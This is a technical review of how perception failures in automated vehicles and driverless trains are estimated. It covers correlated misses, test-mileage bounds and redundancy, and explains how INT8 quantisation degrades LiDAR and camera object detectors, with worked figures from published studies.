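*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) connects such runs to crashes by defining hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. Engineers estimate how often the situation arises and how often the detector produces such a sequence there, then multiply the two. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the method to a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. For a detector that misses 10% of frames, the probability of fourteen misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁴ if misses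 are independent and about 1 in 180 if they come in runs averaging five frames.

*Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, by Si, Krini and colleagues, suggests accepting a pedestrian whom the detector finds in at least two of three frames, and calculates that this raises performance from 90.2% to 97.3%. The paper states that the frames must be independent, but three frames from one camera span less than a tenth of a second. The detector may do the same thing in all three, in which case the vote adds nothing. The calculation also treats 90.2% as the probability of detecting a pedestrian, but it is an average precision.

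### The rule of three

If failures are rare, a test may well end without one. Suppose the true probability of failure is *p* per trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 300 encounters without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

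The same rule applies to hours. To support a target of one failure in ten million hours, a company needs about 30 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would take about three years and five months, and would cover 1.5 billion kilometres at an average of 50 km/h. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million hours.

Counting frames instead of hours gives the same bound. A thousand failure-free hours contain 108 million frames, so the rule gives a bound of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ failures per frame. At 108,000 frames per hour, that is 0.003 failures per hour, or 3/1,000.

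The test driving must also resemble the intended use, and the system must stay the same throughout. If an engineer converts the network to INT8 halfway through, the deployed model is strictly a new system, and its count of test hours starts at zero. Running the old and new models on the same images takes much less data, but it measures only the difference between them, not the hourly failure rate.

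Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated the cost of testing perception directly against human drivers. They used Germany's 2019 rate of about 250 million kilometres driven per road death and assumed that the public would want automated vehicles to be at least ten times safer. In the most favourable case, the test needs 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them by hand would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Automatic labelling would cost less, but the test would still need the same number of images.

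### From classifier error to a train's hazard rate

Measuring the parts and calculating the failure rate for the whole system takes less testing. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) does this for freight trains with no staff on board, running at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. The paper adopts a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the one failure in ten million hours used above.

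They analyse one detection module with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the hazard and works back to the faults that could cause it. If several faults must happen together, their probabilities multiply, provided the faults are independent. If any one fault is enough, their probabilities approximately add when they are small. The module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel runs a neural network and the other runs conventional image processing. A component called a voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. The module can miss an obstacle if both channels fail together, or if they disagree and the voter mishandles the disagreement.

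The complete system has three such modules, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles, a probability of 0.04.
2. Both channels of a module miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.04² = 0.0016.
3. All three modules miss it with a probability of 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
4. The train meets an obstacle, or a spell of degraded images, twice in 24 hours. The hazard rate is therefore 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

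This is almost 300 times better than the target. They report a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, but their inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This mistake does not affect the final figure.

Gleirscher and colleagues also modelled faults in the sensors, the voter and the links between them, and found that these have little effect on the result. It depends almost entirely on the 4% and on the assumption that this figure can be multiplied by itself six times. The 4% is illustrative. Published error rates for image classification led them to expect that no channel would currently do better than 2%. Those published rates are per image, but the calculation requires a rate per encounter, and a train takes many images of an obstacle as it approaches.

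### Do redundant sensors fail independently?

Six cameras pointed at the same track can fail together because they share the same obstacle, light and weather. Gleirscher and colleagues accept that fog or snow can blind both channels, but expect at least one to detect the problem and stop the train. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed in its low-visibility case, Tesla's software for detecting poor visibility failed to detect it or warned too late.

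For the image-processing software, they propose to record which pixels each channel relied on and to use a chi-squared test to check for a link between the two sets of pixels. They report no results from it. Finding no link would not be enough, because two channels that look at different pixels can both miss a grey object on grey ballast. The test should compare the channels' misses instead.

Data from cars allow that comparison for two kinds of sensor. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded whether each detector found each of 187,544 objects. If their misses were independent, the share of objects that both missed would equal the product of their miss rates.

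| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both, if independent | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

The observed figure is higher in every distance band, and nearly twice as high for the closest objects. These are misses per labelled frame on a benchmark, where a box in the wrong place counts as a miss, so the rates are much higher than a car's failure rate. LiDAR found most of the nearby objects that the camera missed, so a second sensor still helps a great deal, though less than multiplying the two sensors' miss rates would suggest.

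Two networks that use the same kind of data probably make more similar errors. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects in tiny images. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74, even when the two networks had different designs and no training images in common. These are toy tasks, and the researchers note that the results do not apply directly to physically different sensors such as cameras, LiDAR and radar. But for any two channels that each fail with probability *p* and whose failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is about ρ*p* + *p*². When *p* is small, the first term dominates unless ρ is just as small.

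Putting correlated failures into the rail calculation changes its result:

| Assumption | All six channels miss | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All channels independent | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 290 times better |
| Correlation of 0.6 within each module, modules independent | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 times worse |
| One obstacle in 10,000 is invisible to every channel | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 83 times worse |

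The lower rows are not estimates for a real train, because the 0.6 comes from the toy tasks and the one in 10,000 is invented. They do show that, with two encounters a day, a real train can meet the target only if at most about one obstacle in 830,000 makes all the channels fail at once. Adding more cameras of the same kind does not help meet that limit, because an obstacle that is invisible to six is probably invisible to eight. Radar or LiDAR might help, and Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding them.

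*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) notes that fusion methods, which combine data from several sensors, can also mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. A system may then be relying on one good sensor while its safety calculation assumes two. The researchers have released software that adds 94 kinds of simulated fault to camera, LiDAR and radar recordings, which engineers could use to see which faults make several sensors miss the same object. The paper's examples show the damaged data but do not measure detection errors.

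Showing that subsystems fail independently, or close enough to it, takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that two independent subsystems would cut their requirement from 1.5 trillion test images to about 52 million, but that a correlation of only 0.01 would raise it to 37 billion. For the train, the rule of three puts the direct test at about 2.5 million encounters with obstacles, with none missed by every channel. Staging encounters or replaying recordings would avoid the hours of empty track between them, but the bound on the failure rate would hold only if the obstacles, light and weather matched what the trains meet in service.

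## How does quantisation work, and where does its error come from?

A measured failure rate applies only to the network it was measured on. Converting that network to INT8 changes almost every number inside it. Most of the changes are tiny, but in one LiDAR detector they cut the pedestrian score from 50.55 to 1.71. The causes are simple arithmetic, and an engineer can often find them before running the converted network.

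### Divide, round, clamp, multiply back

A network contains two kinds of number. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations are the intermediate results that the network computes afresh for each image or LiDAR scan. Layers handle both in blocks, or tensors. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, describe the usual conversion, which maps a real number *x* to an integer *q* and then back to an approximation *x̂*. With signed 8-bit integers it is:

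*q* = clamp(round(*x* / *s*) + *z*, −128, 127)

*x̂* = *s* × (*q* − *z*)

The step *s* is the gap between neighbouring values the integers can represent, and the zero point *z* is the integer that stands for real zero. Clamping replaces anything above 127 with 127 and anything below −128 with −128. The simpler symmetric version sets *z* to 0, and its step must be the largest absolute value in a tensor divided by 127 to cover every value.

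Suppose the largest value in a sample of activations is 5.08, which gives a step of 0.04. Adding a single outlier of 50.8 to the sample raises the step to 0.4. The values in the table are invented.

| Original value | Integer, step 0.04 | Value afterwards | Integer, step 0.4 | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.27 | −32 | −1.28 | −3 | −1.2 |
| 2.05 | 51 | 2.04 | 5 | 2.0 |
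| 6.00 | 127 (150 before clamping) | 5.08 | 15 | 6.0 |
| 50.80 | 127 (1,270 before clamping) | 5.08 | 127 | 50.8 |

With the smaller step, the first three values are restored to within 0.01 of their originals. The last two exceed the range and are both restored as 5.08, which is clipping error. The larger step clips nothing, but it turns 0.15 into zero and moves −1.27 by 0.07, because one outlier has made the rounding ten times coarser for every other number in the tensor.

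Rounding moves a value by at most half the step size *s*. If the error *e* is spread evenly between −*s*/2 and *s*/2, its variance is the average of *e*² over that interval, which is *s*²/12. *MCAQ-YOLO* (Seo, Elbasani and Lee, 2025) and *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) both use this approximation. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 0.012 for a step of 0.04 and 0.12 for a step of 0.4, so making the step ten times larger makes the variance a hundred times larger.

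*FP8 Quantization* (2022) splits the expected squared error into a rounding term and a clipping term. When a layer adds up many numbers, rounding errors partly cancel because they are about as often positive as negative. Clipping always pulls large values towards zero, so its errors can shift the whole sum in one direction.

The *s*²/12 formula does not hold when a group of values is small compared with the step. If all of them are below half a step, they become zero, and the network loses everything they encoded.

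### Why many numbers share one step

Besides saving memory, going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the cost of multiplication by a factor of about 16, according to Nagel and colleagues. That saving comes from doing sums in integers. A layer multiplies weights by activations and adds up the products. If all the weights in a sum share a step *s*ᵥᵥ and all the activations share a step *s*ₓ, the chip can add integer products and apply the steps once, at the end:

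output = *s*ᵥᵥ × *s*ₓ × Σ(weight integer × activation integer)

A quantised layer keeps the running total in 32 bits, then rounds the result back to 8 bits for the next layer, adding a new rounding error.

A layer computes each output channel, one of the parallel feature maps it produces, as a separate sum. The weights for each output channel can therefore have their own step, and the products can still be added directly. This is called per-channel quantisation, as opposed to using one step for the whole tensor. Using a separate step for each channel of the activations is harder, because each sum combines products from different input channels, and the chip would have to rescale them before adding.

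The choice between one weight step per tensor and one per channel can decide whether a network works at all. In Nagel and colleagues' tests, MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, classified 71.72% of benchmark images correctly in FP32. With one step per tensor it scored 0.12%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, and with one step per channel it scored 70.65%. Some channels had much larger weights than others, so the shared step left the small ones with hardly any usable levels. For chips that support only one step per tensor, engineers can multiply a channel's weights in one layer and divide the matching weights in the next by the same factor, which evens out the ranges without changing the network's answers. Together with a related correction to the activations, this raised the per-tensor version to 70.92%.

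Adding or joining two activation tensors raises the same problem. The chip needs both tensors on the same step to add them, and if their steps differ, it has to re-round at least one to join them into a single tensor. When one tensor holds values in the hundreds and the other holds values below 1, a shared step large enough for the first is too coarse for the second.

### Choosing the range

An engineer can read the range of the weights from the trained network, but the range of the activations depends on the input. With dynamic quantisation, the software measures each activation tensor's range while the network runs, as *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) describes. With static quantisation, the engineer fixes the ranges beforehand by running sample inputs through the network, a step called range calibration. *EdgeLPR* (2026), a study of how vehicles recognise places from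 LiDAR scans, uses static ranges because measuring them during inference adds time. However, a static range clips any activation in a new scene that exceeds the range found in the sample.

*Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, compares three ways to set the range from a sample. Min–max uses the smallest and largest values, so it clips nothing in the sample, but one outlier can determine the step size. Percentile calibration ignores a small share of extreme values. The third method searches for the range with the smallest mean squared error. Entropy calibration, another common choice, picks the range that keeps the distribution of values closest to the original.

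An outlier can still widen a range chosen to minimise squared error. If one activation in 10,000 were 50.8 and the rest lay within ±5.08, clipping at 5.08 would give a mean squared error of about 0.21, almost all of it from the outlier. Widening the range to cover the outlier would give 0.013. Minimising the error would therefore give a range of about ±48, which rounds the ordinary values coarsely.

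Whether to clip outliers depends on whether they carry information the network needs. *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026) reports its best results with clipping at the 99.99th percentile. The clipped values were brief spikes that carried no information about the class. An earlier attempt using entropy calibration without retraining left the network 19 to 20 percentage points below the full-precision model.

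In *Moving Like a Human*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026) found the opposite for a tiny detector that follows people from a drone. Its box-size output is usually small but occasionally large, when a person is close. A common calibration tool averages the range over successive batches, which made the range too narrow for those rare large values, so the converted detector clipped every big box. Its average precision at an overlap of 0.25 was 0.702 in FP32, 0.361 with averaged ranges and 0.694 with min–max ranges. In a variant of the network that carries information from frame to frame, the score with averaging fell from 0.274 with 40 calibration clips to 0.228 with 100, because each extra batch pulled the range back towards the usual small values.

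Road datasets contain rare cases of this kind. BDD100K, the driving dataset from which Karjol and Hanna drew their 1,024 calibration images, has 714,000 labelled cars and about 5,000 riders in 100,000 images. A random sample of 1,024 images would include perhaps fifty to seventy riders, so whether the chosen ranges suit them depends partly on chance.

### Retraining and mixed number formats

According to Nagel and colleagues, post-training quantisation, whose main step is range calibration, is usually enough to bring an 8-bit network close to full-precision accuracy.

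Quantisation-aware training simulates rounding, which has no useful gradient because its output is flat between jumps. The training software therefore usually computes gradients as if rounding left the value unchanged. The method needs labelled data, a training pipeline and time.

When a model mixes number formats, the layers that stay in floating point often use 16 bits (FP16). *SysNoise* (2023) gives the layout of FP16 as 1 sign bit, 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. The exponent makes the gap between neighbouring values grow with their size, from about 0.0005 near 0.85 to 0.5 near 600. A tensor can therefore hold both large and small numbers, and converting from FP32 to FP16 normally loses almost no accuracy.

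The number of bits can also vary across an image. Seo and colleagues gave detailed parts more bits than plain ones, using 4.2 bits on average, and scored 3.5 points higher in mAP@0.5 than with 4 bits everywhere. With 3 to 6 bits, their scores fell by 15% to 18% for people and 4% to 6% for helmets, a difference they attribute to people's irregular outlines. Their images came from construction sites, so the figures may not apply to pedestrians in traffic.

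### PointPillars: how a LiDAR detector loses its score

PointPillars is a fast LiDAR detector that divides the ground into small squares and treats the points above each square as one column, or pillar. A small encoder summarises each pillar, and the summaries form a flat grid that ordinary image-processing layers can handle.

Fuengfusin, Yoneda and Suganuma (2026) converted PointPillars to INT8 and tested it on the KITTI driving recordings in *Mixed Precision PointPillars for Efficient 3D Object Detection with TensorRT*. TensorRT is Nvidia's software for running trained networks on its chips. The full-precision model's average precision for cars of moderate difficulty was 78.49. Plain conversion reduced it to 21.43, and quantisation-aware training raised it to 64.7.

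A second set of results, measured after conversion to TensorRT, gives 37.00 for plain INT8 and 72.32 with retraining. The paper does not explain the difference. Cars were also the least affected class. The table shows average precision at moderate difficulty for each class, mAP over the three classes, and the time per scan on an Nvidia Jetson Orin board.

| Version | Car | Cyclist | Pedestrian | mAP | Time (ms) |
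|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 78.49 | 64.89 | 50.55 | 64.64 | 32.91 |
| FP16 | 78.49 | 64.71 | 50.53 | 64.58 | 18.27 |
| INT8, no retraining | 37.00 | 0.64 | 1.71 | 13.12 | 14.77 |
| INT8, retrained | 72.32 | 56.82 | 45.58 | 58.24 | 14.77 |
| INT8 with layer 1 in FP16 | 74.68 | 61.46 | 47.94 | 61.36 | 14.29 |
| INT8 with three layers in FP16 | 77.52 | 63.78 | 50.23 | 63.84 | 18.40 |
| The same three layers, retrained | 78.58 | 64.01 | 50.83 | 64.47 | 18.40 |

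These are benchmark scores, and a lower one can come from missed detections, false alarms or badly placed boxes.

To find which layers caused the loss of accuracy, Fuengfusin and colleagues converted one of the 23 weight layers at a time to INT8 and left the others in FP32. Layer 1, in the pillar encoder, was the most sensitive, followed by layer 22, which outputs the box positions and sizes, and layer 3, an early layer of the main network. Keeping all three in FP16 recovered 98% of the lost mAP without retraining. Layer 1 alone accounted for 94%.

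They attribute the problem to the wide spread of LiDAR values and to extreme outliers. The inputs to layer 1 show the effect of the spread. In the original *PointPillars* (2018) design, each point enters with nine numbers: its three coordinates, its reflectance, its distances from the average point in its pillar along three axes, and two offsets from the pillar's centre. The coordinates run to tens of metres, while the pillars are only 0.16 metres wide. If the farthest coordinate is 70 metres, a symmetric 8-bit scale shared by all nine numbers has a step of 70/127, or 0.55 metres. An offset from the pillar's centre is at most 0.08 metres along each axis, so it always rounds to zero. Reflectance, if it runs from 0 to 1, is reduced to three levels. The encoder therefore loses each point's position within its pillar, which probably matters most for pedestrians and cyclists, who fill only a few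 pillars.

Lis, Kryjak and Gorgoń (2025), in *LiFT*, addressed the same conflict for a LiDAR detector on nuScenes. Covering −54 to 54 metres with 8 bits gives a step of about 40 centimetres, but the detector's pillars are only 15 centimetres wide. They split each coordinate into a coarse part, which is a multiple of 42 centimetres, and a remainder. The remainder spans only 42 centimetres, so 8 bits resolve it to less than 2 millimetres. This works only if each part has its own step size. With this split and quantisation-aware training, they kept the whole detector in INT8 and reached an mAP of 51.84.

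An older experiment also suggests that activations are harder to quantise than weights. In *Optimisation of the PointPillars network for 3D object detection in point clouds* (2020), the best version used only 2 bits per weight in its main network but kept its activation functions in FP32.

### Why four frames beat 4,096

Fuengfusin and colleagues kept layer 1 in FP32 and applied min–max calibration to the other layers. They tested several sample sizes, calibrating five times at each size with different random frames. The mAP was 23.82 points higher with four frames than with 4,096.

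Under min–max, using more data can increase the error, because the largest value in the sample sets the step and a larger sample is more likely to contain an extreme value. The largest measured input to the first convolutional layer rose with the number of frames. Four frames usually contain no extreme outlier, so the step stays small. The converted network clips outliers that appear later, but for this detector clipping did less harm than rounding all other values more coarsely.

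The result therefore applies to min–max calibration and does not show that calibration data are harmful. Using only four frames happens to clip extreme values. A percentile could clip them deliberately while drawing on thousands of frames, but the paper does not test this. Clipping can remove important values, as with the drone detector, whose extreme values were the large boxes of nearby people. Fuengfusin and colleagues found that easy, moderate and hard objects lost score in the same way, and they conclude that the method remains robust in high-risk scenarios. That goes further than the evidence, because all three grades consist of ordinary KITTI cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and four frames cannot represent unusual scenes.

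The time column also weakens the case for the three-layer mix. On the Jetson Orin, the mix is slightly less accurate than using FP16 throughout, and slightly slower because the chip spends time converting between formats. Only the version with layer 1 in FP16 is worth considering there. It is 4 milliseconds faster than plain FP16 but lowers mAP by 3.2 points. A car at 60 mph travels about 11 centimetres in 4 milliseconds. On a desktop graphics card, the three-layer mix was 0.03 milliseconds faster than FP16.

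### A detector that reported nothing

In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) converted a YOLO26 detector to INT8 to measure greenhouse cucumbers with a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer. The converted detector was the fastest they measured on the Pi, at 793 milliseconds per image instead of 1,929, but it returned no detections on any of the 50 captures. This fault depends on the detector's output layout, so it could also occur on a road.

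The network's last layer puts all the values for a detection in one tensor, including box coordinates from 0 to 640 pixels and a confidence from 0 to 1. These values share a single quantisation step, which here was 7.71. Every confidence therefore rounds to zero (0.85, for example, is only 0.11 of a step), so no detection could pass any threshold.

Kaur and colleagues tried min–max, entropy and percentile ranges, as well as a separate weight step for each channel, and argue that no calibration could have worked. Covering 640 pixels with 255 steps requires a step of at least 2.51, but a confidence of 0.85 rounds up to one step only if the step is at most 1.70 (they give 1.63), so even a step of 2.51 would have rounded it to 0. A step of 1.70 would clip every coordinate above about 434, roughly the right-hand third of the image, and would still turn each confidence into either 0 or 1.70. Their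 explanation of the 7.71 step is incomplete, since 255 steps of that size cover nearly 2,000, three times the width of the image.

Keeping the final part of the network, the detection head, in FP32 fixed the problem. Every capture then produced a detection, in 1,406 milliseconds. The head held only 12.6% of the convolution weights, so most of the memory saving remained. The average error in cucumber length was 1.12 centimetres, compared with 0.82 for the full-precision model, but the test used only seven cucumbers, so the difference could be due to chance.

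Kaur and colleagues name YOLOv10, RT-DETR and DETR, alongside YOLO26, as detectors that share this layout. These are general-purpose detectors that could be used on roads. They produce a final list of boxes directly, while older designs need a separate step to delete duplicates. *Fisher-aware Quantization for DETR Detectors with Critical-category Objectives* (2024) describes how DETR-type networks give box coordinates as fractions of the image size, so for DETR the conflict arises only if the exported version scales the coordinates to pixels and joins them to the scores.

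YOLOv8 has separate branches for boxes and confidences. *Edge-AI Perception Node for Cooperative Road-Safety Enforcement and Connected-Vehicle Integration* (2026) uses the smallest version of YOLOv8 in a roadside unit that detects traffic violations, and runs it in FP16, which can represent both box values and confidences. An INT8 version would avoid the conflict between their ranges only if the export kept the branches in separate tensors.

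### Position encodings in camera-based 3D detection

Cameras do not measure distance, so a camera-based 3D detector needs another way to connect pixels with places around the car. PETR, a family of such detectors, computes a position encoding for each part of the image and adds it to the image features. The encoding represents where in space that part of the image could lie.

*FQ-PETR* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that PETR's position encodings range over about ±130 and its image features over ±4. Because the network adds them, they share a quantisation step of about 1. The features can then take at most nine integer values, and they effectively use three to five because most lie close to zero. On nuScenes, PETR's mAP fell from 31.42 in FP32 to 20.67 in INT8 with one established post-training method and to 22.81 with another.

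The large values come from an inverse sigmoid in the encoding, which stretches numbers between 0 and 1 over a much wider range. Near the edges of the detection area it returns values up to 11.5, and later layers amplify them. Yu and colleagues replaced it with a version that takes a single point at a depth of 30 metres for each part of the image and interpolates between three learned reference encodings along each axis. This shrinks the range to ±29.7 and the quantisation step to about 0.23, so the image features can take up to 35 integer values.

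They also changed the conversion of softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into weights adding up to 1. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, so a rounding error in a score multiplies its exponential. With a step of 5, rounding can shift a score by up to 2.5, which changes its exponential by a factor of up to 12. Their version subtracts the largest score from every score, so that none is above zero, and then sets anything below −20 to −20, where the exponential is practically zero. This reduces the step to about 0.16.

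With both changes, the INT8 detector scored between 31.34 and 31.46, against 31.49 for the redesigned network in FP32. The redesign requires retraining, so Yu and colleagues compared it with quantisation-aware training of the original network, which reached 30.3 after 24 passes through the training data and did not improve with 36. Retraining with the original position encoding recovered about 90% of the lost accuracy. Speed rose from 7.1 to 27.6 frames per second on a desktop graphics card, but a vehicle's computer may not match that gain.

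## Does a quantised detector miss more or raise more false alarms?

In studies that report precision and recall, the clearest pattern is that quantised detectors miss more objects, because they tend to give real objects lower confidence scores and more of those objects fall below the threshold. False alarms can increase or decrease. The INT8 scores of PointPillars and PETR do not distinguish between missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes.

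### A large detector, a small one and a distilled one

Karjol and Hanna trained a large and a small YOLOv8 detector on 70,000 driving images from BDD100K and converted them to INT8 without retraining. They trained the small one in two ways, on the labelled images alone and by distillation from the large one.

Ordinary training compares a network's output with labels that mark each image patch as either containing a pedestrian or not. Distillation also trains a small network, the student, to match the scores of a large one, the teacher. The teacher might score a pedestrian in the open at 0.95, one half hidden behind a van at 0.45, and a litter bin of similar shape at 0.10. The student therefore learns how much each patch resembles a pedestrian, which the labels don't show.

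The training software adjusts the student to reduce a single number, the loss. In outline:

loss = α × (error against the labels) + β × (first difference from the teacher) + γ × (second difference from the teacher)

The two differences are usually in the class scores and the boxes. Another setting, the temperature *T*, brings out differences between low scores. A detector turns a raw output *x* into a score of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so raw outputs of −4 and −7 for two image patches give scores of 0.018 and 0.001, both practically zero. Dividing the raw outputs by a temperature of 4 gives 0.27 and 0.15, so the student can learn that the teacher gave the first patch a higher pedestrian score than the second.

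Karjol and Hanna set α to 0.5, which halves the weight of the labels, and say this makes the student robust to INT8. That is plausible, since all-or-nothing labels push a network towards extreme outputs, which widen the range the integers must cover. But they leave a systematic test of β, γ and *T* to future work, so it isn't clear that α matters more than the other settings.

A recall of 0.554 means that the detector misses 446 of every 1,000 labelled objects. Converting recall this way gives:

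| Detector | Misses per 1,000, FP32 | Misses per 1,000, INT8 | Relative fall in recall | Relative fall in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 446 | 580 | 24% | 23.4% |
| Small, distilled | 517 | 577 | 12% | 5.6% |

In the large detector, mAP and recall fell by about the same proportion, but in the distilled one, recall fell more than twice as much as mAP. An engineer who saw only the 5.6% fall in mAP would not expect the distilled detector to miss 60 more objects in every 1,000.

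A detector that finds 423 objects at a precision of 0.748 must have reported about 566 boxes, of which roughly 140 were wrong. Karjol and Hanna found that the distilled detector's false alarm rate was 44% lower than the large INT8 detector's, which gives the 0.55 in the table.

| Detector | Precision | Misses per 1,000 objects | False alarms per 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, FP32 | 0.718 | 446 | about 220 |
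| Large, INT8 | about 0.55 | 580 | about 340 |
| Small, labels only, INT8 | 0.653 | 584 | about 220 |
| Small, distilled, INT8 | 0.748 | 577 | about 140 |

Conversion to INT8 made the large detector miss about 130 more objects and raise about 120 more false alarms per 1,000 objects. All three INT8 detectors miss almost the same number, so the large one's extra size no longer helps it find more objects. Distillation cut the small detector's false alarms by about a third but prevented only seven misses per 1,000 objects, so it does far more to reduce needless braking than to prevent missed pedestrians.

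Karjol and Hanna conclude that accurate detection on such hardware requires distillation. Their evidence is too narrow to support this because it comes from one benchmark, one family of detectors and a desktop graphics card. They did not try quantisation-aware training, and keeping a few layers in floating point might have restored the large detector's accuracy, as it did for PointPillars.

### Which threshold?

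Karjol and Hanna's precision and recall presumably come from the validation tool made by Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv8. According to Ultralytics' *YOLO Performance Metrics*, the tool calculates both at the threshold that gives the highest F1 score, averaged over the classes. It finds that threshold separately for each model. If conversion lowers a detector's scores, the tool will therefore evaluate the INT8 version at a lower threshold, which hides part of the change. In a car, the threshold stays the same unless an engineer resets it, so the converted detector could miss more than 577 objects per 1,000 on the same images.

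The best F1 score can also occur at a different balance of precision and recall. This may be why the distilled detector's recall fell so much more than its mAP, since some of the fall could be a move along the same precision-recall curve towards fewer, more reliable boxes. Averaging over classes gives a class with few objects as much weight as cars, so the counts per 1,000 are exact only for a test set with equal numbers of each class.

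Ultralytics' beginner lesson *Reading Detection Metrics Honestly* includes a four-image example in which the tool's table lists a recall of 0.80 for people, but recall is 0.54 at the software's prediction threshold of 0.25. The lesson warns readers not to quote the table's columns as the model's precision.

Even mAP depends on a score cut-off, below which boxes are ignored. For a small YOLO26 model, Ultralytics measured an mAP@0.5:0.95 of 0.402 with a cut-off of 0.001 and 0.336 with a cut-off of 0.25. FP32 and INT8 mAP values are comparable only if both use the same cut-off.

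Karjol and Hanna's "false alarm rate" is one minus precision, so it depends on how many real objects are in the images. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm in every 100 frames. If it finds 100 pedestrians in those frames on a busy street, its false alarm rate is about 1%. On a country road where it finds only one, the rate is 50%, although the car would brake unnecessarily just as often. Measuring false alarms per kilometre requires running the detector on continuous driving, including long stretches with nobody in view.

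### Lower scores or lost objects?

In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026) trained a YOLO-family detector to find ships in satellite images, converted it to INT8 without retraining, and measured both versions at the same threshold of 0.30. The figures below count any ship found, whatever type the detector assigned to it.

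| | Floating point | INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed ships | 267 | 394 |
| False alarms | 236 | 198 |
| Recall | 83.8% | 76.1% |
| Precision | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Average precision | 86.1% | 81.4% |

The INT8 detector gave lower scores than the original to three quarters of the ships that both found, and its recall was lower at every threshold. When Goudemant and colleagues reduced the INT8 detector's threshold to 0.10, the share of ships it missed fell from 24% to 17%, close to the 16% that the original missed at 0.30, but false alarms increased. They estimate that if the satellite sent down a small image of each detection, false alarms would make up 28% of the data at the lower threshold, compared with 17% at the higher one.

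Lowering the detection threshold is a good trade-off for a satellite looking for ships, because a missed detection cannot be recovered and a false alarm only wastes transmission time. A car that brakes hard for a false alarm may be hit from behind, so its engineers have less room to lower the threshold.

Goudemant and colleagues describe the loss as largely a shifted operating point and, to a lesser degree, lost information. As an invented example, suppose the original network scores two pedestrians at 0.60 and 0.42 and a litter bin at 0.30, and the threshold is 0.40. If the converted network scores them at 0.45, 0.28 and 0.18, it misses the second pedestrian, but lowering the threshold to 0.25 restores the original result. If it instead scores them at 0.45, 0.15 and 0.22, it has lost information, because any threshold low enough to keep the second pedestrian also lets in the bin.

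Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so a pure shift in the scores would leave it unchanged. For the ships it fell by 4.7 points, so some information was lost, even though adjusting the threshold recovered most of the misses.

Quantisation degraded the type labels more. mAP averaged over the ten most common ship types fell from 68.9 to 59.0. One reason is that the software deletes duplicate boxes only within a class, and the INT8 detector more often put two boxes with different types on one ship, the second of which counts as a false alarm for its class. A road detector that deletes duplicates in the same way could report one person on a bicycle as both a rider and a pedestrian. Seo and colleagues also found that low-precision number formats generally harm classification more than box placement.

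In the extreme case every score is zero and no threshold helps. This happened to the cucumber detector that Kaur and colleagues converted. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) reports a second example, in which the smallest YOLOv8 model was converted to an INT8 file about a quarter the size of the original. The box coordinates were intact at all 8,400 output positions, but every class score was zero. The researchers did not trace the cause, which could lie in the conversion, the image preparation or the software that ran the file. The converted model was also slower than the original in their test, so its only advantage was its size.

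A breakdown of misses can tell an engineer how much a new threshold might recover. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) gives one for a full-precision network that detects drones. Of its 15,215 misses:

- 67.6% were drones that the network found but scored below the threshold;
- 21.7% had a box above the threshold, but in the wrong place;
- 8.7% had a good box that the duplicate-removal step deleted;
- 2.0% had no overlapping box at any recorded score.

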